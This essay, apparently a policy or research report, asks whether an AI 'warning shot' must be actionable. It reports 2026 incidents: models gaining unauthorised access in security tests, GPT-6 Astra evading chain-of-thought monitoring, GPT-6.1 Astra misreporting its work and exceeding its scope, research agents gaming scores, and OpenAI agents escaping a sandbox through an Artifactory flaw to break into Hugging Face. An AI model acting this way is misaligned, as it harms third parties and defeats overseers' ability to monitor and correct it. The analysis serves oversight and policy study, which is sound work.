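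Erik Dahl's theory of preventive action, from *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), is the best-known version of the actionability requirement. Dahl compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway and argued that intelligence prevents attacks when it is precise and its recipients are receptive to it. Before Midway, American codebreakers identified the Japanese target, and the admiral in command believed them and positioned his carriers to meet the attack. Before Pearl Harbor, the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a message labeled a war warning, but the likely targets it listed were thousands of miles from Hawaii. Historians disagree about how much the commanders could have done with the message, and so about how good a warning it was, but they don't need to show that it was useful to call it a warning.

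Dahl was explaining why some attacks fail, and for that purpose he was right to ask which intelligence people could use. As Proctor points out, Dahl's measure of success suits attacks, because a government either stops an attack or suffers it. It works less well for slower dangers, such as instability in another country, where it may be unclear for years whether anyone has succeeded.

Officials also use the word "warning" when there is almost no room to act. The US Defense Department's handbook on the subject, which Proctor quotes, defines tactical warning as a near-term warning of an imminent or ongoing attack. According to the handbook, decision-makers may have little or no time to reduce the risk, but the message should still arrive soon enough for them to avoid surprise. Many of these messages would not count as warnings under the strict definition.

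Other scholars start from cases in which governments do not respond to a warning. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl 1997) examines this gap between warning and response in the prevention of crises between and within states. Specialists disagree about what preventive diplomacy covers, but all accept that it needs early warning. The idea of such a gap makes sense only if a warning can exist without the response that should have followed.

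That counts against a definition requiring someone to respond, but it doesn't refute the strict view, which requires only that a response be available. A defender of the strict view can describe most of the cases that interest George and Holl as actionable warnings that governments ignored. Their work supports distinguishing whether a response is available from whether anyone is willing to make it. Proctor's evidence bears more directly on whether a warning needs an available response.

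### Medical tests without a treatment

Medicine has an explicit rule that resembles the strict view. In 1968, James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner drew up ten principles of screening for the World Health Organization, and health services still use versions of them. One principle is that there should be an accepted treatment for patients whose disease the screening finds. Others are that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available and that there should be an agreed policy on whom to treat.

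Screening means testing people who have not reported symptoms. It takes up their time, frightens some of them with false alarms, and uses money that could have gone to people who are already ill. If a health service has no treatment to offer, early detection may only give patients more years of knowing that they are ill. Wilson and Jungner therefore had good reason to ask about treatment before anyone sets up a screening programme. But their criterion was for deciding whether to screen, not whether a symptom or test result indicates disease. A shadow on a scan can be evidence of cancer even if the cancer is incurable.

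Huntington's disease shows that the rule does not settle whether a particular person should take a test. The disease affects the brain and usually begins in middle age, and each child of an affected parent has a one in two chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. Since 1993 laboratories have been able to test for the mutation directly, so a healthy 25-year-old can learn whether she is likely to develop the disease. There is no cure. Most people at risk have chosen not to take the test, but a substantial minority take it. Some want to decide whether to have children, or whether to save for care or spend their money while they are well. Others can't bear the uncertainty. On average, half of those with an affected parent learn that they don't carry the mutation.

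A defender of the strict view can reply that these people do have responses. A couple who use embryo testing do, because it protects their children. Someone who rearranges her savings uses the news well but doesn't reduce her own danger. A man who takes the test only to end his uncertainty has no response, but he still has an intelligible reason for wanting it. The calculation of a signal's value leaves him out because it counts only the benefits of making a better choice.

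An AI company deciding whether to pay for an expensive search for deception in its models is in much the same position as a health service considering a screening programme, and it can reasonably ask what it would do with a positive result. The engineer with the logs already has the result, so the only question left is whom to tell. The comparison with Huntington's disease doesn't help with that question, because a person at risk can decide for herself whether she wants to know, while a company that decides the public has no use for the news about its model is deciding for everyone.

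In all these fields, the lack of a remedy can be a reason not to look for a danger or not to alarm people about it. Intelligence comes closest to making a response part of the definition of a warning, but even there Proctor asks only for someone who can decide what to do, even if no measure is available yet.

### What the strict view would hide

Suppose regulators investigate the company that published its weights and find that it had no plan for a serious fault. The company's lawyer answers that the logs showed a danger to which nobody had a response, so by the accepted definition the company received no warning. His facts are correct, but both the danger and the lack of a response resulted from the company's own carelessness. The definition therefore lets the company use evidence of its negligence as a defence.

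A supporter of the strict view can answer that the regulators are looking at the wrong moment. The company was careless on release day, when it could still have kept the weights, and any sign of trouble before then was a warning it could have acted on. This is a fair answer if there was such a sign. If the model behaved perfectly until after its release, the company ignored no earlier warning. Its fault was that it had not prepared for any bad news, and the bad news in the logs exposed this. The regulators need to be able to say that the company received a warning and, through its own fault, could not use it.

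The strict view also rewards people for staying unprepared. Suppose two developers have similar models. One pays for a rapid shutdown system, trains staff to use it and keeps an older model ready as a replacement, while the other does none of this. If both models start to deceive their overseers, only the careful developer has received a warning under the strict view. If a law required companies to report all warnings to a regulator, the careless developer would have nothing to report. Even without planning to avoid reporting, a manager who doubted the value of a shutdown system would see that having one brought extra duties.

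Intelligence agencies have had a milder form of the same problem. Proctor objects to definitions that limit strategic warning to a set period, such as six months to two years ahead, because an organisation can avoid an inconvenient task by dismissing a threat outside that period as somebody else's work. A definition that requires a remedy to be available would be even easier to exploit, because a company controls its own preparations much more than an agency controls the timing of a foreign threat.

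One repair is to count a response as available if the actor would have had it after taking reasonable care. Under that rule the careless developer did receive a warning, because a reasonable developer would have been able to shut the model down. This answers the worry about incentives. But people would have to agree on what reasonable care required before they could say whether an event was a warning, and they might argue about that for years. The repair also defeats the purpose of the original definition, because it counts the careless developer's logs as a warning although nobody could act on them. The official who expected every warning to be a chance to stop would again be wrong.

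Another difficulty is that whether evidence is actionable depends on who receives it and when. Suppose a developer can act on a set of logs but its users cannot, and parliament has time to legislate in March but not in April. If a warning must be actionable, the logs would seem to be a warning to the developer but not to its users, and to stop being a warning to parliament at the end of March, although their contents have not changed.

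On the strict view, an incident can be a warning for one party and not for another without contradiction, just as chocolate is poisonous to dogs and not to people. A supporter of the view can avoid inconsistency by saying "a warning for the developer in January". In practice, though, people ask whether an incident was a warning shot without saying for whom, and newspapers will print the answer without the qualification.

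The actionability criterion avoids the qualification by asking whether *some* actor could have responded *when the event happened*, which gives each event a single, permanent status. But this brings back the false comfort that the strict view was meant to remove. If a developer could have withdrawn its model in the first hour, the incident counts as a warning shot, even if parliament could do nothing and rivals were about to release models just as dangerous. An official who hears that there was a warning shot learns only that someone could have done something at the time. The strict view therefore needs either a qualification that people will tend to leave out or a general rule under which calling an event a warning shot guarantees very little.

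Requiring a warning to be actionable can also create false comfort. If only incidents that came with a remedy count, people may hear that there have been no AI warning shots so far and conclude that nothing alarming has happened. How much this could distort an estimate of the danger depends on the probabilities.

### Three ways to define the term

The strict definition has some advantages. It is short, it fits the sentry's shot, and it forces anyone who predicts a warning shot to say what people would do after it. Requiring an available response is sensible for a narrow purpose, such as deciding when to wake a minister at night. But that is a rule about when to raise an alarm, and it would work just as well without changing the meaning of "warning".

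A graded definition avoids the sharp boundary by letting an event be more or less of a warning, depending on how strongly it indicates a danger and how much anyone could do about it. The tests of actionability also come in degrees. The problem is combining evidence and response in one score, for example by marking each from 0 to 1 and multiplying the marks.

| Event | Evidence of danger | Response available | Score | Strict definition | Two labels |
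|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified records, model on the company's servers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | Warning | Warning, actionable for the developer |
| Falsified records, weights published | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | Not a warning | Warning, barely actionable for anyone |
| One odd reply from a chatbot that is easy to withdraw | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Not a warning | Weak evidence, with a response ready |

The published model and the odd chatbot both score 0.09, but they call for opposite reactions. People who know the published model is dangerous need to find a defence, and studying the logs further will add little to their reasons for doing so. People who have seen one odd reply already have a remedy but need more evidence before using it. The marks are invented, but any single score would have the same fault. The strict definition also puts both events in the same class.

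The remaining option is to use two labels, "warning" for the evidence and "actionable" for what a named actor can do at a stated time. The regulators can say that the careless company received a warning but could not act on it because of its own choices. The island inquiry can report a good warning and a lack of shelters. Parliament's position changes in April while the evidence in the logs stays the same. The evidence and the response can still be graded, but separately.

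Labeling warnings as actionable or non-actionable causes more trouble than using a single label. People drop qualifiers, and an official who hears only "warning" may still assume that she has time to act. Proctor criticizes the division between strategic and tactical warning partly because "strategic" sounds important, so people can come to treat anything without that label as a lesser matter. "Actionable" could have the same effect. He also argues that daily crises lead policymakers to prefer information they can act on at once over analysis that would let them prepare. An agency that sorted its warnings this way might stop reading the non-actionable ones, which would include the dangers most in need of a new remedy.

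To help keep the two ideas apart, one could reserve "warning shot" for events that someone can act on and call the rest "warning signs". This would fit the image of the sentry, but the EA Forum's entry already uses the same two terms for a different distinction, and another meaning would add to the confusion. It is simpler to use "warning" for the evidence and to state each time who can do what about it and by when. A minister who reads "warning, no known response" would still learn that somebody should be looking for a response.

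## What happens when no technical fix is known?

When a minister reads "warning, no known response", the missing response is usually a technical fix that would remove the cause of the behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers have no such fixes for the failures that matter most, and won't find them by watching their systems fail.

### Apollo 1 and the alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed all three astronauts during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could work out that the movement of a door had probably worn the insulation off a silver-plated copper wire, close to a cooling line that tended to leak. The cabin was full of pure oxygen and contained flammable materials. The crew could not open the hatch without first venting the cabin, and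 the vent controls were behind the fire. NASA built a new spacecraft, and fifteen of its next sixteen missions succeeded.

Alchemists also saw some of their colleagues go mad from mercury, but they didn't know which of their substances was the poison, so they didn't know what to do differently.

One argument for halting AI development is that a failure helps people build a safer system only if they can trace it to something they can change. NASA could do that because people had designed every part of the spacecraft. Nobody designs the inner workings of a large AI model. Its developer uses an automatic process to adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe AIs as "grown and not crafted". When a model does something nobody asked for, the developer can't look for a faulty part, so it retrains the model until the behaviour is rare.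 Whatever produced the behaviour may still be there, and a more capable model may do something worse. On this view, more warnings will not lead developers to a safe design, so the sensible response is to stop building more powerful systems.

Their example is sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after several widely reported cases that they link to psychosis and suicide.

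The contrast between NASA and the alchemists is less sharp than it looks. The board that investigated Apollo 1 never identified exactly what started the fire. NASA knew enough to remove all the plausible causes, so it changed the wiring, the cabin materials, the hatch and the air the crew breathed on the launch pad. It also flew no astronauts for twenty months after the fire.

The alchemists could also have responded by giving up alchemy. Because they did not know the cause, they would have had to abandon the whole laboratory to get rid of one jar.

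They could also have experimented. If one of twenty substances is poisonous, a workshop that keeps setting aside half the suspects and watching who falls ill can find it in about five rounds, without a theory of poisoning. But mercury can take years to drive someone mad, and each round would harm people's health. Trial and error works when results come quickly and the experimenters survive their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither condition will hold for a superintelligent AI.

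### Removing a cause and hiding a symptom

Suppose the company whose model rewrote its records starts penalising the model whenever a checker catches it, and the detected rate falls from one task in 100 to one in 10,000. The model may have stopped rewriting records except by occasional mistake, or it may have learned to behave well only under the conditions the checker covers. The checker's figures are the same in both cases. The difference shows up when something changes, such as the type of task or the model's capability.

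Even a large reduction in a model's failure rate can leave many failures at scale. If a company's model does a million tasks a day, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce incidents from 10,000 a day to 100. Testers also can't easily confirm that a rate is low. If they run 1,000 tests and see no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 incidents a day. This estimate assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use.

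A remedy can work even when nobody knows the cause of the problem. The Royal Navy issued lemon juice against scurvy from 1795, more than a century before anyone identified vitamin C. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which protected sailors much less well. Nobody knew what the active ingredient was, so nobody could tell which changes would spoil the remedy, and scurvy broke out on the British Arctic expedition of 1875.

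Anthropic is in a similar position with one fault in its models. In 2026 it investigated four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It found that Claude Mythos 5 tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on with its task, a fault the company calls biased reasoning. Staff reran the model from different points in the record with altered evidence and examined its internal activity. They then searched the training data and earlier models for the fault's origin, but could not find a single root cause.

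Anthropic did find that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. It also admits that its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

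This investigation was much fuller than those Yudkowsky and Soares say AI companies carry out. It described the fault precisely and showed which evidence changed the model's behaviour, but it did not identify the underlying mechanism.

### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how far trial and error can go when AI systems do the work. They chose ten failures that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about half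 an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to see, and the agent then tried again. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.91 on an honesty test has closed 0.51 / 0.60, or 85%, of the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. That mean is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, so an agent gained nothing by improving only on the easiest.

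The researchers used several checks that could show whether a method had merely taught a model to pass the tests. They rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

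The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains carried over to the larger models, and the audits found improvement for almost every failure. But when the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the models learned to do well on that test and the results did not generalise. Training against a varied set of tests changed behaviour more broadly.

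Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each devising their own methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. However, the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning scores are inflated because each was the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

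In the experiment closest to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 was the agent, and it worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's score on the Petri audits to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. It used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. The audits covered only the ten failures that the agent was working on, so the result provides little evidence about other failures.

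This evidence weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that developers cannot learn from failures they don't understand. The agents did not explain why a model deceives people, but their methods worked on tests and models they had never seen. Someone warned of a measurable failure may have a partial remedy within days, at about four dollars an hour per agent.

The remedies are only partial. In sycophancy runs comparing versions of the set-up, the agents closed between 17% and 29% of the gap. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that the agents were only doing faster what AI companies already do, which is to retrain until the behaviour is rarer.

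The term "well-characterized" in the title also limits the result to failures that somebody has already noticed and learned to measure. An agent has nothing to work on if the failure is new, or so rare that no benchmark catches it. Chen and colleagues list this as a way their approach could fail, and add that failures which appear only after days of work would be much slower to study. They did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported depended on cheating, but they warn that an agent more intent on a high score could tamper with the results.

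The first useful response to an unfamiliar warning is often to build a test. The engineer with the falsified records could turn her logs of the behaviour into a set of tests for agents to work on, which she couldn't do if the behaviour had never left a trace.

### When test results improve and oversight gets harder

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the company's most aligned model so far. In one test, staff gave models extremely hard tasks and planted tempting targets that the models were not supposed to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for the targets in 56% of tests with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

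OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Much of OpenAI's oversight depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from such tests and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It still concludes that it needs ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought.

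The two findings are hard to interpret together. The number of flags a model receives depends on how often it misbehaves and how likely a monitor is to detect it. If a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks and a monitor detects half of those cases, it flags 1% of tasks. That rate would fall to 0.5% if the model misbehaved half as often, or if the monitor became half as likely to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitors look at what a model does as well as what it writes, so poorer visibility probably doesn't explain all of Astra's improvement, but the number of flags isn't enough to determine how much of it is real.

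Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports a less reassuring result from an outside test. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The tests had different set-ups, and a more capable model may simply complete more of the attacks it begins. Even so, the cause of the fault probably remains, since the fault disappeared in OpenAI's test but grew in the institute's.

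At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some of OpenAI's tests it gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint, the company had also reduced what it calls laziness, where a model gives up on difficult tasks, and had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits.

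This supports what Yudkowsky and Soares say about fixes. If OpenAI had removed the cause of deception in Astra, it is hard to see why an updated version would deceive more. The company seems to have found a balance between persistence and obedience that further training upset. But the tests did detect the problem, and OpenAI could respond by not releasing the model, even without solving it.

### What a warning changes inside a company

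Soares, posting as So8res (2022), had earlier doubted in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* that warnings would help much. The discussion centred on governments, which had done little about dangerous biological research after COVID-19. Two alignment researchers replied that governments were not the audience they had in mind.

Rohin Shah wrote that he usually thought of a warning shot as making it clear that the risk is real, which would lead to more work on alignment and make it easier to persuade AI companies to adopt particular safety techniques. He agreed with Soares that a warning was unlikely to substitute for a technical approach. Evan Hubinger was unsure whether warning shots would ever happen, but he mainly hoped they would change the behavior of companies already sensitive to AI risk, such as OpenAI and DeepMind.

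On their view, a warning can be useful even when no fix exists, because it can prompt people to look for one. That search is the research programme in the earlier calculation, a weak response that still gives a signal some value.

Another commenter, Thomas Larsen, gave an 80% probability that a warning shot would make civilisation put more resources into alignment and proceed more cautiously, and a 70% probability that this would then be enough, for a combined 56%. He expected OpenAI to move most of its resources to alignment research. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted this and offered to bet.

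The events of 2026 fit Hubinger's modest hope better than Larsen's estimate. OpenAI changed its practices after the Hugging Face incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. These measures are substantial, but they fall far short of redirecting most of a company's resources. They also cannot show that the extra research will succeed, which Shah and Soares both thought a warning could not guarantee.

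### Stopping without a fix

A developer can hold back without being able to explain a model's fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in the summer and autumn of 2026, and their pauses show what a developer can stop when it doesn't know how to repair a model.

| Developer and activity stopped | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger isolation of research systems, wider monitoring |
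| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | For the outside tests, new requirements for the partners who run them |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Gap in the network controls closed, further attempts to break the defences |
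| OpenAI: the model involved in the September incident | Indefinite | None, as OpenAI said it would not resume training it |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given | Better results on staying within scope and reporting honestly |

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research wherever they could run code or use tools connected to the internet, and then decided case by case what could resume. The two-week pause in training was narrower than some headlines suggested. OpenAI's policy newsletter said the pause did not cover all research or all training, and did not cover any customer products.

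Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a broader reason for slowing down. The newsletter thezvi quotes him telling a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Security repairs alone would not address that, so the pause was at least partly a response to a fault in the models that OpenAI could not fully fix.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. But on 31 August, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

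The September pause began with a training run in which an agent reached the public internet from a system that was supposed to be offline. Monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then stopped all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the two conditions for restarting. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and it had to do more red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own defences to find weaknesses.

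OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The model misbehaved anyway, which makes this a very clear case of a known symptom without a known fix. OpenAI lost little by abandoning that one model, since it had others.

### When can a pause end?

A developer that stops until it can repair a model may never restart. The pauses that ended in 2026 avoided this problem because their conditions concerned the containment around the models. Engineers design networks, access rights and monitoring systems, so when one of these fails they can usually find the weak point and repair it, as NASA did with the spacecraft. OpenAI had written down its assumptions, including that the model could not reach the live internet, so the September incident showed which one was wrong. The training runs restarted inside better containment, without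 an explanation of why the models had behaved as they did.

This is a reasonable way to end a pause, provided the containment holds. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had its own agents attack the rebuilt defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and concluded that no easy way remained to reach the internet without monitors noticing. OpenAI set this test and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

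Conditions about a model's behaviour are harder to check. On 18 August OpenAI said its largest run would wait while it gathered "more evidence of alignment". When it reported the restart two weeks later, it said new safety and security requirements were in place. The same post includes Astra's improved alignment results but not the level required for the run to resume. Without a stated level, nobody outside the company can tell whether the models met the condition or the company relaxed it.

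OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its eventual aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

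A pause can also end without a fix or better containment if new evidence shows that danger is less likely than it seemed. In the invented figures used earlier, an alarm raised the probability of danger from 10% to 47%, and keeping a system off the market was worthwhile above 33%. Suppose the developer pauses after the alarm and runs a second test, independent of the first, which a safe model passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. If the system passes, the probability of danger falls to about 28%, which is below the 33% threshold, so releasing it is the better choice.

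If the developer can no longer follow the model's reasoning, a dangerous model might pass the second test 70% of the time. Passing then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only to 41%, and the pause should continue. The loss of visibility that OpenAI reported therefore matters even if Astra is as well behaved as its scores suggest. When a model is harder to read, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety, so ending the next pause is harder to justify.

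A developer can start a pause without knowing how it will end. Holding a system back while looking for a remedy has the same benefit as holding it back for good, and the developer can still release it later. A pause also loses less when an older model can do most of the work, as GPT-6 Astra can while its successor is held back. But the losses grow with time, and a developer that has set no condition for ending the pause will be tempted to treat a few months without incident as evidence. If the search finds no remedy, and no test brings the probability below 33%, the developer should give the system up.

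## What happens when no institution has the authority to act?

A developer can withdraw its own system without anyone's permission, but if it wants to continue, someone else needs the legal power to make it stop. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows who had that power and who lacked it.

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that make its products refuse such work, to measure the models' full ability. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the software that supplied the sandbox with program packages, and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into the servers that ran its live service, using credentials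 they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists 41 machines on which the agents ran code and four private code repositories they copied.

An internal research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, did the rest.

### Who knew, and who could give an order

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew | Who could order the agents to stop |
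|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue | OpenAI's on-call staff | OpenAI |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline | OpenAI's incident responders | OpenAI |
| 7–8 July | Security tests resume, and agents reach the internet a day later | Apparently nobody | OpenAI |
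| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which sees an intruder it can't identify | OpenAI, which doesn't know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were | OpenAI, which still doesn't know |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and stops the test | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Everyone | OpenAI |
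| 2 August | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Everyone | OpenAI, and perhaps the Commission |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | Everyone, in detail | No change |
| 29–30 September | Six companies sign a White House accord, and a Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | Everyone | No change |

The first two warnings reached OpenAI, the one organisation that could act on them. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, it controlled the test and could have ended the run at once. Its staff had already worked out that agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and move through the network, but they advised that stopping was unnecessary. After 5 July the company removed shared credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests within two days. According to OpenAI, the leaders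 responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance, although another team had noticed agents using it in late May. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face removed the intruder from its own machines, closed the flaws and rebuilt the affected systems, but it could not stop the agents at their source because it did not know whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it could not tell which model was behind the attack and had reported the incident to law enforcement. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the logs, which were full of real attack commands, so staff used an open-weight model on their own servers. The company advised other defenders to have such a model ready in advance.

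On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the breach. Until then, the victim and the company responsible had been investigating the same attack separately.

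From that point OpenAI gave every order. It stopped the test on 20 July, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI (2026) said that its own Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review.

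OpenAI also chose what outsiders would examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, two research organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The alert of 27 June and the compromise of 5 July both came earlier, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the two occasions when it could most easily have prevented the attack.

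### What the law allowed

Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report, notes that no American law required a developer to be able to shut down its models. It also describes one federal intervention, in which the Commerce Department used an export law to delay the public release of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because they could carry out cyberattacks. Officials who wanted to act had found a law they could use to delay a release, but it is hard to see how the same approach would have stopped a test of an unreleased model on OpenAI's own network.

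Criminal law didn't fit well either. Under American computer intrusion law, liability generally depends on what a person intended, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack. In The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says he strongly believes there was no malicious intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that autonomous systems raise difficult questions for such statutes.

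Civil law offered more options. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports Ohm's view that victims might use state laws on negligence and product liability, and that federal and state laws against unfair or deceptive practices might also apply. On 29 September a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a judge to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group wins, the ruling will be the first order OpenAI has received from outside the company over the attack, but the group filed its case eleven weeks after the attack ended.

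Ohm and the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, both wanted clearer liability. Hawley put the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Ohm suggested strict liability when AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that a company would pay even if no one proved it was careless. Liability gives a developer a reason to heed its own warnings. But it would not have helped Hugging Face during the weekend of the attack, when the company needed someone to switch off the agents.

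State law mostly required disclosure. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties, but the law does not let anyone order a developer to shut down a model. New York's law had not yet taken effect. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

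The European Union came closest to having the necessary power. Its AI Act had placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August, twenty days after the attack ended. Joana Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes a European association of small technology companies that called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence". According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission restrict the sale of a model, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

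Whether those powers cover the July incident is disputed. The Act generally exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the incident. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but says they begin to apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the European market, as he believes happened with Hugging Face. His reading is sensible, since tests are exempt because they are kept where they cannot harm the public, but a court may still prefer the lawyers' reading.

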